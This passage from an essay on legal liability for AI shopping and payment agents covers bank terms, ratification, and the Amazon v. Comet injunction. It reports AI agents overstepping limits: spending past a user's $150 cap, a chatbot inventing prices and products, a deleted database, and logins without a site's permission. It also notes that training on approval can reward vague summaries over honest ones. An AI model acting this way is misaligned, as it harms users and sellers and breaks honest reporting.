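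The card networks have begun to add their own rules. According to Goodwin, Visa requires companies that offer payments by AI agents to register, verify the user's instruction, enforce controls that match what the user delegated, and keep records. These rules should make it easier to show later whether Ana set a limit of $150, but they don't prevent her from suing a provider whose software exceeded it.

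*Bankerna* (Colliander, 2026) reports that several large US banks have tightened their terms while building their own AI assistants. Wells Fargo's new terms, which took effect on November 24, 2026, treat an AI agent's instructions as "initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification," as quoted in *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026). Because the contract attributes the instructions to the customer, the bank doesn't need the customer's later approval. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Bank of America prefers to have a human approve transfers before money leaves an account.

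Citi's terms go further and make customers responsible even when someone hacks the AI agent, according to 송 (2026), in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*. That may conflict with Regulation E, because a hacker is someone other than the consumer, has no authority from her, and was not willingly given her login. A bank's terms can't remove protection that the regulation gives consumers, so Citi may have trouble enforcing this term against a customer whose agent was hacked.

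### The founder who honored the wrong prices

Desai and Riedl cite an April 2026 *New York Times* profile of a founder who used AI tools to run a company, including its customer service. When the software quoted wrong prices, he honored them, and he kept testing it to prevent further errors. The company, Medvi, sells weight-loss drugs through other firms' doctors and pharmacies. Its chatbot made up drug prices and also offered products that Medvi didn't sell, according to eWeek's *Man Turns $20K and AI Tools Into a $1.8B Telehealth Business*. (The profile has critics. Marcus, in *The back story behind the first “$1.8 Billion” dollar “AI Company*, objects to its glorifying Medvi and passes on a friend's doubts about the reported revenue.)

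Suppose the chatbot quotes $100 for a drug that costs $200, a customer orders it, and the founder knowingly honors the price. If a human salesperson had quoted that price without authority, the founder would have ratified the sale by honoring it. With the chatbot, he is probably keeping a contract that already binds the company, because the offer came from the company's own website and the customer had no reason to doubt it.

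If the chatbot had quoted $1, the customer should have realized that something was wrong, and the company could probably have refused. Honoring the price would then have been a free choice and a good example of fresh assent. The company would also have known the material fact, as long as it looked at the quotes. If it had told its staff to honor whatever the chatbot said, it would have accepted the risk of some very low prices.

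Even if the company approved the offers of products that didn't exist, it couldn't supply them. At most, it could refund the customer or pay damages.

Honoring old quotes also didn't permit the chatbot to issue more like them, and his testing shows that he wanted it to stop. But if he had honored wrong prices for months and let the chatbot continue, customers who knew this could have argued that they reasonably relied on the next wrong price.

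### No assistant to sue or release

If the salesperson had been human, the company could have claimed its lost $100 from them before ratifying the sale, but would usually have given up that claim by ratifying. With a chatbot, there is no salesperson to release from liability. The company can claim only from the software's supplier, and their contract may exclude that claim.

Third parties also lose their claim for breach of the warranty of authority. If the law doesn't treat a program's purchase as Ana's, the railway can't sue the program and has to find a claim against the provider. Venable writes more generally that there is no independent legal actor to "absorb or share liability."

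A provider would like Ana's approval to release it from liability, as approval would normally release a human assistant. That seems fair if she could have returned the ticket for a full refund, but ratification doesn't release the provider unless it is her agent. If the provider promised that the software would never exceed a limit, it broke that promise when the software paid $170. Her decision to travel affects how much she lost, not whether the provider broke its promise.

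Goodwin gives an example of a harder dispute, in which an AI agent books a connecting flight that meets all the user's instructions but leaves her one hour to clear customs and recheck her bags. Suppose she looks at the itinerary and taps "Keep." She knows the times but may not know that she has to collect her bags, so it is doubtful that she has approved a connection she can't make. Goodwin expects courts to decide such disputes case by case, based on what the user said, what the agent understood, and what records exist.

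Participants at a 2025 Consumer Bankers Association symposium doubted that many consumers would bring claims over small amounts against providers, given the cost and the arbitration clauses in most terms of service. A New York enforcement attorney has argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). This seems right, at least for limits that the user clearly recorded, because the provider could have built the software to enforce them.

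Providers may instead write terms under which a user gives up any claim once an undo window closes. They would then profit from short windows and notices that are easy to miss. It would be fairer to let a user keep a purchase without giving up her claim.

### Approving one act and permitting the next

Ana's decision to keep the $170 ticket doesn't permit her delegate to exceed a limit again. Software can easily treat it as permission, because the same tap may close the transaction, update the model of her preferences, and change what the software will do without asking her. Suppose it learns that she accepts fares 13% above the last one she accepted. If she keeps each ticket, it will pay about $280 by the fifth trip, although she never raised her $150 limit.

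Repeated approval can create implied authority. Frankfurt Kurnit suggests this might happen when a user has repeatedly let an AI agent perform a category of tasks without intervening. But not intervening is evidence of permission only if the user knew what the agent was doing and could have stopped it.

A provider's data may not record why a user kept a purchase. Suppose a delegate exceeds its limits on 100 purchases. The user returns 10 and knowingly keeps 30 that she could have returned. She keeps the other 60 because she never noticed the price or could not get a refund. The data would show that she kept 90% of the purchases, but she kept only 75% of the 40 that she knew about and could have returned.

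A rating can also be mistaken for permission. A thumbs-up on a trip may mean that the train was comfortable, but it doesn't authorize the software to spend more. Training software on later approval can also reward it for avoiding objections, which a vague summary does better than an honest one. A delegate could avoid most of these problems by offering separate choices, such as "Keep it this time" and "Keep it, and you may do this again."

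### Acting first and seeking approval later

A provider might have its software act at once and let the user reverse anything she dislikes. This policy works for a hotel room with free cancellation. The hotel has agreed to the risk of cancellation, and Ana loses nothing if the delegate reserves the last room and then promptly asks her about it.

Letting a user cancel what her delegate has done works less well when the loss falls on sellers or other customers who never agreed to bear it. A delegate that reserves ten rooms and cancels nine keeps other guests out of them, and a hotel that sees this often will stop offering free cancellation. A shop that has already shipped the toner may have to pay for its return. Goodwin notes that sellers usually bear the loss when a credit card customer wins a dispute, and that those with too many disputes risk penalties or losing their payment processor.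 Some users will also claim that they didn't receive what they ordered when they simply regret the purchase.

If an act can't be reversed, the policy leaves the user with no decision to make. PocketOS could not have recovered its database by refusing to approve the deletion. Refusing would be equally useless after a delegate had sent a client an angry email or shown an employer someone's medical records.

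Some acts also need permission from someone other than the user. In March 2026 a federal court in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Comet, a shopping agent made by Perplexity that logged into customers' Amazon accounts at their direction. According to Frankfurt Kurnit, the court found that Comet had the customers' permission but not Amazon's, and that Amazon would probably succeed under computer-access laws. The case is now before the Ninth Circuit. If the ruling stands, a customer's approval of what Comet bought won't make the login lawful.
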